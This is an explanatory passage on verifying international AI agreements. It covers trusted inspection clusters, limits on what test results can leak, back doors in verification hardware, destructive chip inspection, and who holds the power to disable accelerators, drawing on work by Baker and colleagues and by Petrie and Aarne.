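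A state may refuse inspections because it fears they would expose its model weights, methods or military secrets. In the trusted cluster Baker and colleagues describe, the inspecting side supplies and guards the computers so it can trust the results. The inspected state controls the surrounding room, blocks radio signals and checks everyone who leaves, so that nobody can take the secrets out.

The owner also limits what the computers may report. A thousand pass-or-fail results contain at most 125 bytes of information. That is too little to steal the model's weights, but it could reveal part of a short training method if the inspectors chose their tests carefully. The owner could therefore approve only tests that run the model without giving access to individual weights. Human auditors who design new tests as they work would need to see more. AI auditors could have their memories erased afterwards,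 but they may not yet be reliable enough.

A country that declares the locations of its clusters also gives its rival a list of military targets. Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other the locations of their nuclear weapon bases despite a similar risk.

Both sides would worry about back doors in the verification equipment. The owner may fear that a network tap contains a hidden transmitter or can sabotage the cluster, and the inspectors that the owner has altered the tap to hide violations. Baker and colleagues suggest a simple, open design that both sides examine and use. Each side could take apart a random sample of devices, and the owner could physically restrict what the rest can send.

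To inspect a chip, engineers remove its layers one at a time and scan each with an electron microscope, which destroys the chip. They can work on several layers at once if they use a separate copy of the chip for each. They also have to show that the published design contains no back door, because a perfect copy of a malicious design would pass inspection. Baker and colleagues consider such an inspection possible but slow and expensive, especially for a complex AI accelerator. It should be easier for a small guarantee processor, and Petrie and Aarne want its design to be open source for this reason.

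Hardware that can disable accelerators also gives power to whoever authorises their use. A rival could refuse authorisation during a crisis and shut down civilian services along with forbidden training. Petrie and Aarne would require several parties to approve changes to the rules. Baker and colleagues describe a weaker arrangement in which the owner's chips issue the authorisations. Inspectors watching this process could see which accelerators were in use but could not turn them off.
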